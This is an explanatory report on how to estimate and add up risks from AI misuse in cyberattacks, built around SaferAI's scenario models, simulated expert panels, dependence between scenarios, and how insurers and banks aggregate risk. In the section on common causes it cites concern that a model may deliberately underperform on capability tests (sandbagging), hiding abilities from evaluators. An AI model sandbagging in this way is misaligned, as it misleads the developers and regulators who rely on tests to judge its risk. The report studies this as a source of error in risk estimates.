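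*Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* is broader still, with 272 experts rating 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Ratings like these can help analysts decide what to model, but they would be hard to combine into a total. At this breadth, it is difficult even to list the risks without overlap. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large public catalogue of AI risks, contains many overlapping entries.

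SaferAI's team chose narrow scenarios instead, and concluded that covering much more of the total risk without losing accuracy "would require the creation of many more risk models".

### The cost of asking human experts

SaferAI used human experts to estimate only one scenario, and reports that this cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. At that rate, estimating all 560 combinations would cost about $5.6 million, and a team working on them one after another would need about 86 years.

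This is only an illustration. Many of the combinations are too implausible to need a model. The 560 also overlap, since a single attack can involve both phishing and malware, so adding up estimates for all of them would not give the total cyber risk. Later scenarios might take less work, because the experts would know the method and the analysts could reuse some of the baseline research.

But $10,000 looks low. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that experts in such studies may charge several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, $10,000 would pay nine people for less than four hours each, far less time than their 100 estimates and the workshop must have taken. A project that needed hundreds of panels could not rely on experts working for so little.

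Even if the true cost were ten times higher, at $56 million, it would be small compared with annual cybercrime losses in the hundreds of billions. Finding the experts would be harder than paying for the work. Finishing 560 scenarios in one year would require about 86 panels working at the same time, or about 775 people. If only about one in five agreed to take part, as in the ransomware study, SaferAI would have to approach about 3,700 people with suitable knowledge of both AI and cybersecurity.

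The nuclear industry has carried out studies on this scale. Lorenz and Fritz cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants, in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. But a nuclear plant keeps much the same design for decades, so a study that takes years can still describe the plant when the study is finished. Nuclear engineers also have a better idea of when their list of scenarios is complete. Jackson and colleagues note that the ways a reactor can fail can be clearly specified and bounded, unlike those of general-purpose AI systems used in open-ended settings.

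### Replacing the experts with language models

SaferAI's team simulated five experts by giving a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a different invented professional profile for each. For every question, the model analysed the benchmark task, made a first estimate, checked its reasoning and gave a final figure with a range. The team used a single round because a second had made little difference to the quality of the answers. One human specialist then checked all the results for implausible values.

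The team used both human and simulated experts for the ransomware scenario, so it could compare them. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%.

These differences grow when the formula multiplies the factors. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were each 70% below the human experts' estimates, the expected damage would be 37 times smaller. In the study, the human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase total risk was, in at least one case, more than ten times the simulated one.

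Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The human average depended heavily on the highest answers, and the simulated experts had a reasonable argument for lower ones. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts were more sceptical than the humans that an AI model would be of much use to criminals just because it could solve all of Cybench, which contains only hacking puzzles.

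The gap distorts a total either way, because only one of the nine scenarios has human estimates. Suppose all nine carried the same risk, but human estimates were always ten times higher than simulated ones. The scenario with human estimates would then make up 56% of the sum, and a company might spend most of its safety budget on it even though it was no riskier than the others.

Some of the simulated estimates also fell as the benchmark tasks got harder. This should not happen, because every question assumed an AI that could also solve the easier tasks. The simulated experts may have been influenced by how closely a task resembled the attack. They may also have judged the difficulty of the tasks more accurately than the team did when ranking them. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers. A company using such estimates could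 rate a more capable AI model as less dangerous.

A related problem with the simulated experts' ranges helps to explain why the risk fell in two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, when attackers used the best AI of late 2025. The experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Such ranges can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the earlier example, the best guess was 200 attackers, with a range from 150 to 600 and a mean of about 258. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 200 but gives a range from 180 to 220, the mean falls to 200, a drop of more than a fifth, even though the expert has given no reason to expect fewer attackers.

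### How accurate simulated experts are

Comparing simulated experts with human ones only shows whether they agree. Lorenz and Fritz tested the accuracy of simulated experts on questions with known answers. Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber study. For each of three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI agent's score at a time and asked a simulated panel to predict it from the other scores and a description of the agent. For panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. These panels were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores.

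This is a good result, but on an easier kind of question. The panels could see many other agents' scores on the same test, and most of their accuracy came from knowing which agents were being tested. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks. A forecaster can't work out how many criminals will take up ransomware from knowing that one AI agent is better than another, and has no table of similar cases to learn from.

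The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Depending on the benchmark, their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as proper confidence intervals. This matters for SaferAI's method, which relies on the ranges as well as the best guesses.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with their own simulated panels. Across the studies they repeated, the simulated and human panels agreed on most quantities. They differed most on open-ended counts and long-range forecasts, where every panel was least certain. Lorenz and Fritz traced one consistent gap in the ransomware study to a question that was unclear about what the experts should take as given. When they reworded it and ran the simulated panels again, the estimates became consistent. Repeating the simulation was cheap, whereas reassembling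 nine specialists to clarify one question would be expensive. However, they already had the human answers when they reworded the question, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement at the first attempt would have been.

Two other studies are relevant to whether simulated experts give low estimates and agree too much. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five language models and a group of cybersecurity professionals rated the risk in 18 situations. The senior and specialist professionals gave higher ratings on average than both the language models and the participants as a whole, so part of the difference may be between these professionals and everyone else.

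*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of many language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' ran from 0% to 70%. Newer models' answers were even closer together. The question is much more speculative than how often a gang breaks into a company, but the result suggests that agreement among simulated experts is a poor sign of certainty. SaferAI's five simulated experts all came from the same language model, and their answers also varied less than those of the human experts.

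The main language models in these cyber studies date from 2025, and newer ones may estimate better. But even perfect simulated experts would replace only part of the work, because analysts would still have to describe the attack in each new scenario, find data for the baseline and have a specialist check it. If each of 560 scenarios needed 50 estimates, as the ransomware one did, a reviewer would have to look through 28,000 estimates.

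### Rough estimates for many scenarios

Another way to cover more scenarios is to estimate each one less precisely. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues took this approach in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Probabilistic risk assessment is the engineering practice of listing accident sequences, estimating how often each would happen and how bad it would be, and combining the results. As Murray and colleagues describe the adapted version, assessors place each scenario in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, with bands wide enough to span orders of magnitude. Severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic, and the two bands together give one of ten risk levels. For likelihood, the assessors need only three probabilities:

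P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

The method also finds scenarios differently. SaferAI started from known attackers and known attacks. Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system and have assessors work through its capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Jackson and colleagues explain that assessors look for harm from what the system does badly as well as from what it does well, and trace the links from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, consider this a robust way to cover the possibilities. Murray and colleagues agree that it is systematic but say it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

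Wide bands make it hard to tell whether a total close to a limit exceeds it. Suppose a release affects 30 scenarios that don't overlap, and assessors place each in a band from $1 million to $10 million a year. The total is between $30 million and $300 million, so it could be above or below the $100 million limit. Using the middle of each band doesn't solve this, because there is more than one way to calculate the middle. The ordinary average of $1 million and $10 million is $5.5 million, which gives a total of $165 million. On a scale where each step multiplies by ten, the midpoint is about $3.2 million, which gives about $95 million.

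Bands are much more useful for showing which scenarios need no further work. If assessors could confidently place 520 of the 560 combinations below $10,000 a year, those 520 together would add less than $5.2 million a year, and nobody would need a more exact figure. Assessing the remaining 40 would cost $400,000 at SaferAI's rate and take one panel about six years. The assessors would need to be confident because wrongly putting a single $50 million scenario in the lowest band would cause a larger error than all the imprecision in the other 519.

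### How quickly estimates go out of date

Analysts can reuse SaferAI's estimates for a new AI model if it falls within the existing scale of benchmark tasks and the rest of the scenario hasn't changed. But AI models have been moving up that scale quickly. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve at least 55% when the team ran its final simulations in October 2025, which is now a year ago. A single panel of human experts estimating all nine scenarios in turn would have needed 72 weeks, about as long as that increase took.

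Once an AI model can solve every task in both benchmarks, the risk model cannot distinguish it from a stronger one. The online critic who questioned SaferAI's approach also doubted that people could learn much from benchmark scores about the likely effects of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026. SaferAI is working on adding other evidence, such as tests in which AI agents attack simulated networks, records of what the agents did, and reports of real incidents. This should improve the estimates, but someone will have to work out how each new kind of evidence relates to each risk factor, and may need to consult the experts again.

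Simulated experts can answer new questions quickly, but they may struggle with the newest AI models too. On one benchmark, Lorenz and Fritz's panels made their largest errors when the hidden agent was better than every agent whose score they had seen. A company faces the same situation when it releases its most capable model so far. Simulated experts also lack recent information unless someone supplies it. GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff, for example, is September 2024.

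Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal data and encrypt the originals, but now it increasingly just steals the data. A model in which victims pay only after their files are encrypted would miss these attacks, even if experts had estimated the chance of encryption well. Ransoms and recovery costs can also change greatly from year to year. The team expects that it will have to keep updating its models and replace some entirely.

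The baseline will be hard to update. The team could estimate a world without useful AI because most of its data came from before criminals had widely adopted it. As more criminals use AI, new crime statistics will increasingly reflect its effects. Analysts will then have to either keep relying on old data or use new data that no longer fit the baseline's definition.

A team therefore cannot cover all of cyber risk just by working for long enough. The cyber study warns that data more than a year old may no longer reflect the current situation. If an estimate also lasts a year and takes eight weeks to make, one panel can keep about six scenarios up to date. After that, each new scenario it adds means letting an old one expire. Keeping all nine current would take two panels, and the $5.6 million for all 560 would become an annual cost.

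## Adding scenarios together

Suppose the developer in the invented example has up-to-date estimates for its three scenarios and has removed any overlap between them. It still has to combine $40 million, $25 million and $10 million into one figure. Adding them is correct if all three are expected annual harms. Adding gives the wrong answer for most other measures a decision-maker might want, such as the typical harm or the harm in a bad year.

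### Why expected harms add up

Take two scenarios that each have a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage in a given year.

| How the two are related | No damage | $100 million | $200 million | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | 80% | 20% | 0% | $20 million |
| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | $20 million |
| Always in the same year | 90% | 0% | 10% | $20 million |

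The expected harm is the same in every row, so a company with a limit only on expected annual harm doesn't need to know how often its scenarios coincide. That frequency matters if the company also wants to limit the chance of a $200 million year, because that chance could be anything from zero to 10%.

Adding harms together works only if they don't affect each other. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies methods from finance and reliability engineering to AI, and writes the total as a sum of separate losses or, more generally, as any function of them. The general version is needed when one loss makes another worse. Suppose two kinds of attack each cost a group of hospitals $10 million alone but $50 million together, because the same few specialists have to repair the damage from both. If each attack has a 10% chance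 of happening each year, analysts who study them separately will report a total expected harm of $2 million a year. The true figure is $2.3 million if the attacks are independent and $5 million if they always coincide.

Scenarios can also compete for the same attackers. Criminals who spend more time on data theft have less time for ransomware. If AI draws 50 people into cybercrime, and three models of different kinds of attack each include all 50 as full-time attackers, the total will include the crimes of 150 people. SaferAI's models estimate the number of attackers separately for each scenario, so adding their results would not prevent this overcounting.

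### Typical values and bad years

Analysts often report a typical value, such as the median, instead of the mean. Unlike means, the medians of separate scenarios generally don't add up to the median of their total. Suppose the uncertainty about each of the developer's three figures follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve in which the natural logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. If that bell curve has a standard deviation (sigma) of 1.5, the harm has a 90% chance of being between about a twelfth and 12 times the median. The mean is e^(1.5²/2), or about 3.1, times the median.

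| Scenario | Mean | Median | Most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | $40 million | $13.0 million | $1.4 million |
| Payment fraud | $25 million | $8.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Data theft | $10 million | $3.2 million | $0.3 million |
| Sum | $75 million | $24.3 million | $2.6 million |

Only the $75 million can be compared with a limit on expected annual harm. The $24 million is the median of the total only if the three harms always rise and fall together. If they are independent, the median is roughly $40 million.

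The last column matters because experts tend to give the most likely value when asked for a best guess, so a developer that added up its analysts' best guesses could report about 3% of the expected harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls it "statistically unsound" to combine such guesses directly across experts or risk factors, so SaferAI's team fits a curve to each expert's answers and samples from it.

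Adding figures for bad years causes a different problem. Perrier describes two such figures that banks commonly use. Value at risk, at the 95% level, is the loss that a firm exceeds in only 5% of years. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of years. Suppose two independent scenarios each have a 4% chance per year of causing $100 million of damage. Each has a value at risk of zero, since it causes no loss in 96% of years. But at least one of them happens in about 8% of years, so the value at risk for the two together is $100 million, rather than the zero you would get by adding the separate figures.

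Expected shortfall is better suited to adding, because the combined figure can never be greater than the sum of the separate figures. The sum is therefore a cautious estimate. Here, expected shortfall is $80 million for each scenario and about $103 million for both together, which is less than the sum of $160 million. SaferAI's simulation provides neither measure, because it estimates only average annual damage.

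### Several events in one year

Some limits apply to the chance of an event, such as an attack that kills more than a certain number of people. If several scenarios could each cause one, the chance of at least one such event lies between two bounds:

largest of p₁, …, pₙ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

If three scenarios each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is between 1% and 3%. It is 1% if they always happen together, 2.97% if they are independent, and 3% if no two can happen together. Adding the probabilities gives 3%, which can overstate this chance by up to a factor of three but can't understate it.

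The chance that all three happen in the same year is much harder to estimate. It is one in a million if they are independent and one in a hundred if they always coincide. A government planning hospital beds or emergency funds would want to know which is closer to the truth, but it can't work that out from the three separate probabilities.

The bounds also get further apart as analysts add scenarios. With 30 scenarios at 1% each, the chance of at least one event is between 1% and 30%. A team that covers more of the risk can end up less sure of this probability unless it also learns how the scenarios are related.

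The same issue comes up within a scenario when attackers have more than one route to their goal. Murray and colleagues combine routes with a formula that assumes independence, but they treat any shared step separately. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of getting into a network and can then try two independent methods of stealing data, each of which works 40% of the time. Each complete route has a 20% chance of success. Treating the two routes as independent gives a 36% chance that at least one works. The correct answer is 32%, because both routes fail if the attackers never get in.

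### Multiplying averages

Dependence also affects the expected harm of a single scenario, because the formula multiplies its factors. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, criminals make 100 attacks and 10% succeed. In the other, they make 1,000 attacks and 50% succeed. The average number of successes is (10 + 500) / 2 = 255. An analyst who averages each factor first gets 550 attacks and a 30% success rate, which multiply to only 165.

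The missing 90 successes are the covariance, which measures how far the two factors move together:

average of (N × P) = average of N × average of P + covariance of N and P

Murray and colleagues say they don't measure the covariance between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although they expect more people to attack when success is more likely. Their simulation uses one expert's answers at a time, so it captures differences between experts but not the possibility that a single expert is unsure about both factors for the same reason.

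Steps in an attack can also succeed or fail together because they depend on the capability of the same AI model. Suppose a weak model would give attackers a 20% chance at each of two steps, and a strong one would give them 80%. If both models are equally likely, the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of passing both. But the chance of passing both is actually 4% with the weak model and 64% with the strong one, which averages 34%. The benchmarks help here because SaferAI's experts estimate each factor for a stated level of capability, so they would give separate answers for the two models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that the benchmark score explains part of why steps succeed or fail together.

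Measuring every remaining relationship would be a huge task. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model with five quantities has ten pairs of quantities, and a model with ten has 45. If all nine cyber scenarios had ten risk factors, as the ransomware one does, there would be 90 factors and 4,005 pairs. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat the quantities as independent, which they consider rarely justified. For example, they say an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But they warn that estimating the relationships could introduce more uncertainty than it removes.

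### Common causes

It is often easier to look for reasons several scenarios might go wrong together. A common cause is a single condition that raises or lowers the risk in several scenarios at once. For example, a new way around a model's safeguards might help fraudsters, ransomware gangs and spies. A successful police operation against a criminal marketplace could hinder all the groups that buy stolen passwords there.

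Murray and colleagues are particularly concerned about capabilities that tests fail to reveal. Their estimates start from benchmark scores, which may be too low because testers didn't try hard enough to get the model's best performance or because the model deliberately did badly (sandbagging). Either would be "a massive common cause of underestimation of the risk across all risk models". They expect the probability of such an error, once included, to matter more than any other number in the calculation.

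In the invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that testers missed something important, in which case each scenario would add four times as much harm as the analysts estimated. The total would be $75 million with 90% probability and $300 million with 10% probability, so the expected harm would be $97.5 million. Leaving out the possible error would understate the expected harm by $22.5 million.

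If the analysts instead gave each scenario an independent 10% chance of a fourfold error, the average would still be $97.5 million. But they would put the chance of a $300 million total at 0.1%, when it is really 10%. They would also put the chance of a total above $100 million at 27% instead of 10%, because an error in any one scenario would be enough to exceed that amount. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the total being considered.

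Common causes also limit how much analysts gain from covering more scenarios. Suppose there are 100 equally large scenarios, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is only 10% of its mean. If every pair has a correlation of 0.25, the figure is 51%, and adding more scenarios would never bring it below 50%.

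SaferAI's nine estimates share possible sources of error, including the two benchmarks and, for eight of them, the language model used in place of the experts. If that model's estimates of how many people will take up cybercrime are too low, they may be too low in all eight scenarios, and adding the scenarios together would not cancel the error.

Harm to different victims within one scenario can also have a common cause. In the stolen-login scenario, a single phishing campaign sends hundreds or thousands of emails. If the message is convincing, many companies lose passwords in the same week. An analyst who treated each company as independent might still get the average number of victims per year right, but would expect the number to vary much less from year to year than it does.

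### Bayesian networks and copulas

A Bayesian network includes the causes that scenarios share in the calculation. It is a diagram in which each circle represents an uncertain factor and each arrow shows one factor influencing another. Analysts then specify how likely each outcome of a factor is for every combination of outcomes of the factors that influence it.

In an invented network, one circle represents whether a new AI model has a hidden hacking ability, and arrows run from it to three types of major attack. The model has a 20% chance of having the ability. Each type of attack has a 10% chance of happening in a year if the model has the ability and a 1% chance if it doesn't, which makes its overall chance 2.8%. If the three types were independent, all of them would happen in the same year about once in 46,000 years. In the network, this happens about once in 5,000 years.

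The network can also be used to update the estimates after an event. If the first type of attack happens, the probability that the model has the hidden ability rises from 20% to 71%, which raises the probability of the second type from 2.8% to 7.4%. With a plain list of scenarios, the estimate for the second type would not change.

SaferAI uses Bayesian networks mainly to connect the steps within each scenario. Murray and colleagues explain that analysts can add a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as a circle with arrows to several steps. All nine networks start from benchmark scores, so it should be possible to join them at those scores and add a circle for how far the scores can be trusted. However, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that the simplified version can calculate the overall chance of a successful attack but not how success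 at one arbitrary step changes the chance of success at another.

Larger networks also need many more estimates. If an outcome depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues add that standard networks don't allow arrows to form a loop. This is a problem for modelling cybercrime, where more attacks lead companies to spend more on defence, which affects the number of attacks.

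Analysts may know that two harms tend to rise together without knowing why. They can then use a copula, which describes how the harms are related separately from how large each one is likely to be. Perrier gives the theorem behind it, named after the mathematician Abe Sklar:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability that harm i is no greater than xᵢ, F is the probability that every harm is no greater than its xᵢ, and C is the copula. In practice, a computer draws a set of linked percentiles, such as the 90th for ransomware and the 85th for fraud, looks up the harm at each percentile, and adds the harms together. It repeats these steps many times. Analysts can change how closely the percentiles are linked without changing their estimates for the separate scenarios.

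The difficulty is choosing the copula. With a correlation of 0.5, the commonly used Gaussian copula implies that when one scenario has a one-in-a-hundred year, the other does too about 13% of the time. For one-in-a-thousand years, the figure is about 5%, and it keeps falling for rarer ones. The t copula, also common, can have the same correlation but keep this figure at 25% or more, however rare the event. Telling the two apart would take many observations of extreme years, which don't exist for AI misuse.

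Past data might not help much anyway. Perrier notes that introducing AI can change the relationship between events as well as the events themselves. Fraud and sabotage may have been largely unrelated when different people carried them out with different tools. If fraudsters and saboteurs come to rely on the same AI model, an improvement in that model could raise the risk of both.

Murray and colleagues say they left copulas out of the cyber models for simplicity, and handle shared causes by adding them to the network. Leaving copulas out was reasonable for nine separate estimates of expected harm, because expected harms can be added even if the scenarios are dependent. It is harder to defend within a scenario, because the formula multiplies factors that are probably correlated. Using the nine models to estimate the chance of an extremely bad year would require adding the missing dependencies.

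### Deaths, money and political harm

Scenarios can be added only if their harms are in the same unit. SaferAI's team measured harm in US dollars for all nine cyberattack scenarios, although it recognised that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm, physical harm and death, especially when they hit critical infrastructure. A sum of the nine would therefore omit any deaths from the two scenarios about sabotaging infrastructure.

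Governments sometimes put a money value on reducing the risk of death, so an analyst could convert deaths into dollars. Suppose the developer's release adds $75 million of economic damage and five expected deaths a year. The total is $85 million if each death is valued at $2 million, which is within the $100 million limit, but $125 million if each is valued at $10 million, which exceeds it. Whether the same release is within the limit therefore depends on the value the analyst chooses.

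The rate doesn't always affect the decision. At $1 million per death, the 1,200 extra deaths a year implied by the biosecurity survey would already come to $1.2 billion, far above the example's limit. Analysts can avoid some arguments by checking whether any seriously proposed rate would change the decision.

Another option is to keep the units separate. Jackson and colleagues describe a California law, SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk using events that cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Exceeding either figure is enough, so nobody has to decide how many dollars a death is worth. The law doesn't say the two figures are equivalent, though treating them that way would give $20 million per death. The drawback of separate units is that there are two totals, so if one version of a model adds more deaths and another adds more economic damage, someone still has to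 choose between them.

Political harm is harder to include because people disagree about what to count. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. If AI-written propaganda changed the result of an election, one person might count the cost of the winner's policies, another might count the loss of a fair vote, and supporters of the winner might see no harm in the result. An analyst could estimate the probability of such an event without putting a price on it and report that probability next to the total, but readers would have to remember that the dollar figure leaves the event out.

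### Mixing cautious estimates with best estimates

Two figures in the same unit may still be different kinds of estimate. Safety analysts often choose cautious assumptions when they lack data, so that any error overstates the risk. Suppose the developer's $40 million for ransomware is a best estimate, but the $25 million for fraud is a cautious upper figure, and a best estimate for fraud would be $8 million. The total of $75 million is then too high to be a best estimate, but it isn't an upper limit either, because ransomware could easily cost more than $40 million.

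Nuclear safety analysts have the same difficulty when they combine the chances that equipment failures, fires and earthquakes will damage a reactor's core. Although all three are expressed as frequencies per year, analysts may have studied some of these hazards in more detail than others and made more cautious assumptions about the rest. NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in these risk analyses, therefore advises decision-makers to understand the basis for each contribution and not to rely on the sum alone.

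In a hypothetical case, analysts make a best estimate that equipment failures would damage a reactor core ten times in a million years. For fires, they use cautious assumptions and get 50, although a more realistic figure would be 15. The reported total is 60, and fires seem to cause most of it. The operator then considers a repair that would halve the risk from equipment failures. This would cut the reported total by only 8%, but it would cut the realistic total of 25 by 20%. The cautious estimate for fires might therefore lead the operator to reject a good repair.

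Even a single AI risk estimate can mix the two approaches. SaferAI's models tend to overestimate risk because they leave out safeguards and defenders' responses. But they also cover only the listed methods of attack and probably underestimate extreme losses, which makes the risk look too low. Nobody has worked out which effect is larger in each scenario, so the sum of the nine could be too high or too low.

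Jackson and colleagues suggest choosing assumptions to suit the decision. They say that setting or enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and upper estimates, but rougher or lower estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguards to improve first. A developer doing both would need two versions of each estimate and would have to add up each version separately.

### How insurers and banks combine risks

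Insurers have to add up very different risks, such as falling share prices and a bad year for storms. Under the EU's Solvency II rules, an insurer that uses the standard formula calculates a capital charge for each type of risk, which is roughly the money it needs to survive all but the worst year in 200. It then combines the charges using correlations that the rules specify. For two charges, A and B, with correlation ρ:

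total = √(A² + B² + 2ρAB)

Two charges of 100 with a correlation of 0.25 give a total of 158. The total would be 200 if the insurer expected both bad years to happen together, and 141 if the correlation were zero. The total is below 200 because the worst year for shares is unlikely to also be the worst year for storms.

An AI developer could easily misuse this formula by applying it to expected losses, which don't get smaller when combined. The formula is meant for losses in bad years. If the developer in the example applied a correlation of 0.25 to its three expected harms, the total would wrongly fall from $75 million to $56 million.

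The formula can also give the wrong total for bad years. It is exact for bell-shaped distributions and some related ones, but AI misuse may involve rare and very large losses. In the earlier example, two scenarios each had a 4% chance of causing $100 million of damage, and each had a value at risk of zero. The formula gives a combined value at risk of zero, whatever the correlation, but the correct answer was $100 million.

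Financial firms have not settled on a better method. In 2010, the Joint Forum, a group of banking, insurance and securities regulators, reviewed how firms combined their risks and found no single approach that all the firms accepted. Firms had built their models for different purposes, and a model that helps managers compare two departments may be unsuitable for judging whether the whole firm could survive a crisis.

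Banks' experience with operational risk is even closer to the problem of AI misuse. Operational risk covers losses from fraud, cyberattacks, failed computer systems and other breakdowns. International rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision used to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for this risk. These models combined records of past losses with hypothetical scenarios. In reforms completed in 2017, the committee replaced them with a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income and past losses, because the models were complicated and different banks' results were hard to compare.

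Banks had advantages that AI developers lack, including years of loss records and regulators who could inspect their models. They also had a reason to prefer low estimates, because lower estimates let them hold less capital. A developer that wants to release a model has a similar reason. But the committee's solution would be difficult to copy, because a developer's income is a poor guide to how much harm its next model could do, and there is no long record of losses from earlier models.

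### Several teams analysing the same risk

Differences between banks' results might partly reflect real differences between the banks. A European research project called ASSURANCE avoided this problem by having seven teams analyse the same ammonia storage plant. The teams still produced very different estimates of how often accidents would happen and how serious they would be. The project traced the disagreements to the teams' choice of assumptions, data and calculation methods.

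Risk is much easier to estimate for an ammonia plant than for an AI model. The plant's tanks and pipes stay in place, engineers understand how the gas spreads, and nobody on the site is looking for new ways to cause a leak. If experienced teams can disagree this much about a plant, two teams' totals for AI risk could be far apart even if both add up their scenarios correctly.

Jackson and colleagues suggest using such differences by keeping several models with different structures and comparing their results. If the results agree, people can have more confidence in the answer, although agreement is less reassuring if the models share a weakness, such as relying on the same benchmark. If the results differ, analysts can look for the assumption responsible.

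Analysts could also average the results. Weather forecasters do this with Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models whose past forecasts were accurate. A model of AI-enabled catastrophes may have no outcomes to check against, in which case the weights would depend mostly on judgement.

Jackson and colleagues add that models can give different totals but support the same decision. One model might estimate the added harm at $50 million a year and another at $500 million, while the same safeguard is the most useful in both. The developer could confidently install that safeguard but still wouldn't know whether the release was within its $100 million limit.

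## Allowing for scenarios that were left out

The developer in the invented example correctly adds its three scenarios to get $75 million a year. Its $100 million limit applies to all the harm the release would add, so whether the release stays within the limit depends on how much harm lies outside those three scenarios. If they account for a fraction c of the total harm (their coverage), the total is $75 million divided by c.

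| Coverage | Total added harm | Within the $100 million limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $83 million | Yes |
| 75% | $100 million | Only just |
| 50% | $150 million | No |
| 25% | $300 million | No |

If coverage falls from 80% to 70%, the total rises from $94 million to $107 million, which is enough to reverse the decision even if the three estimates are exactly right.

Analysts rarely know their scenarios' coverage, because they would have to divide by the total they are trying to estimate. For harm that already exists, they can sometimes take the total from another source. Anterola and colleagues put the annual cost of cybercrime between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If a set of scenarios accounted for $50 billion of losses without AI, its coverage would be between 5% and 50%. Even with an exact figure, analysts would not know the coverage for an AI release, because scenarios that cover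 half of existing cybercrime could cover much more or much less of the harm that AI adds.

Uncertainty about coverage also raises the expected total. Suppose the developer thinks its coverage is equally likely to be 50% or 100%. The total is then equally likely to be $150 million or $75 million, so the expected total is $112.5 million. Using the average coverage of 75% would give only $100 million.

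### Routes missing from a scenario

A scenario can be on the list and still be underestimated, because attackers have ways of carrying it out that the model lacks. The usual remedy is the leak term, which Murray and colleagues set to zero. If any one of several independent methods is enough to complete a step, a model with a leak calculates

P(step succeeds) = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

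Here pᵢ is the chance that method i works, and λ is the chance that attackers succeed in some way the diagram omits.

Suppose the diagram has two methods and each works 40% of the time. The step succeeds 64% of the time without a leak and 68% with a leak of 10%. If the target is well defended and each method works only 5% of the time, the same leak raises the step's success rate from about 10% to 19%. Setting the leak to zero therefore matters most for well-defended targets, such as government networks. It makes no difference to steps that the team doesn't split into methods.

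Records of past attacks can sometimes be used to estimate the leak. If the listed methods should get criminals into 40% of the companies they attack, but criminals actually get into 50%, the leak is about 17%. This estimate only covers methods that criminals have already used, and a new AI model might give them others.

### Scenarios nobody listed

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing scenarios favoured attacks that have been common in the past. Experts had suggested that AI could lead to attacks that are new in every respect, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that also runs on AI. In late 2025, the team thought the bias might be justified because its estimates covered only the next 12 months, and such attacks probably made up a fairly small part of the risk over that period. But a decision to release a model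 can affect risk for much longer than a year, particularly if anyone can download the model and keep it.

An unlikely attack can also make up a large part of the expected harm. If a release creates a 1% annual chance of a new kind of attack that would cost $10 billion, it adds $100 million in expected annual harm. That equals the developer's entire limit, even though nobody would see such an attack in about 99 years out of 100.

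Engineers have often missed scenarios with ordinary causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a paper on how people perceive risk, gives examples. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that losing pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly losses rose.

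The engineers knew about cargo doors, cables and floods, but they missed how one thing would affect another. Analysts looking for gaps in a list of AI scenarios should therefore examine how familiar scenarios could affect one another, as well as imagine new attacks. Something like the levee problem could arise if companies that trusted AI to defend their networks began storing more sensitive data there.

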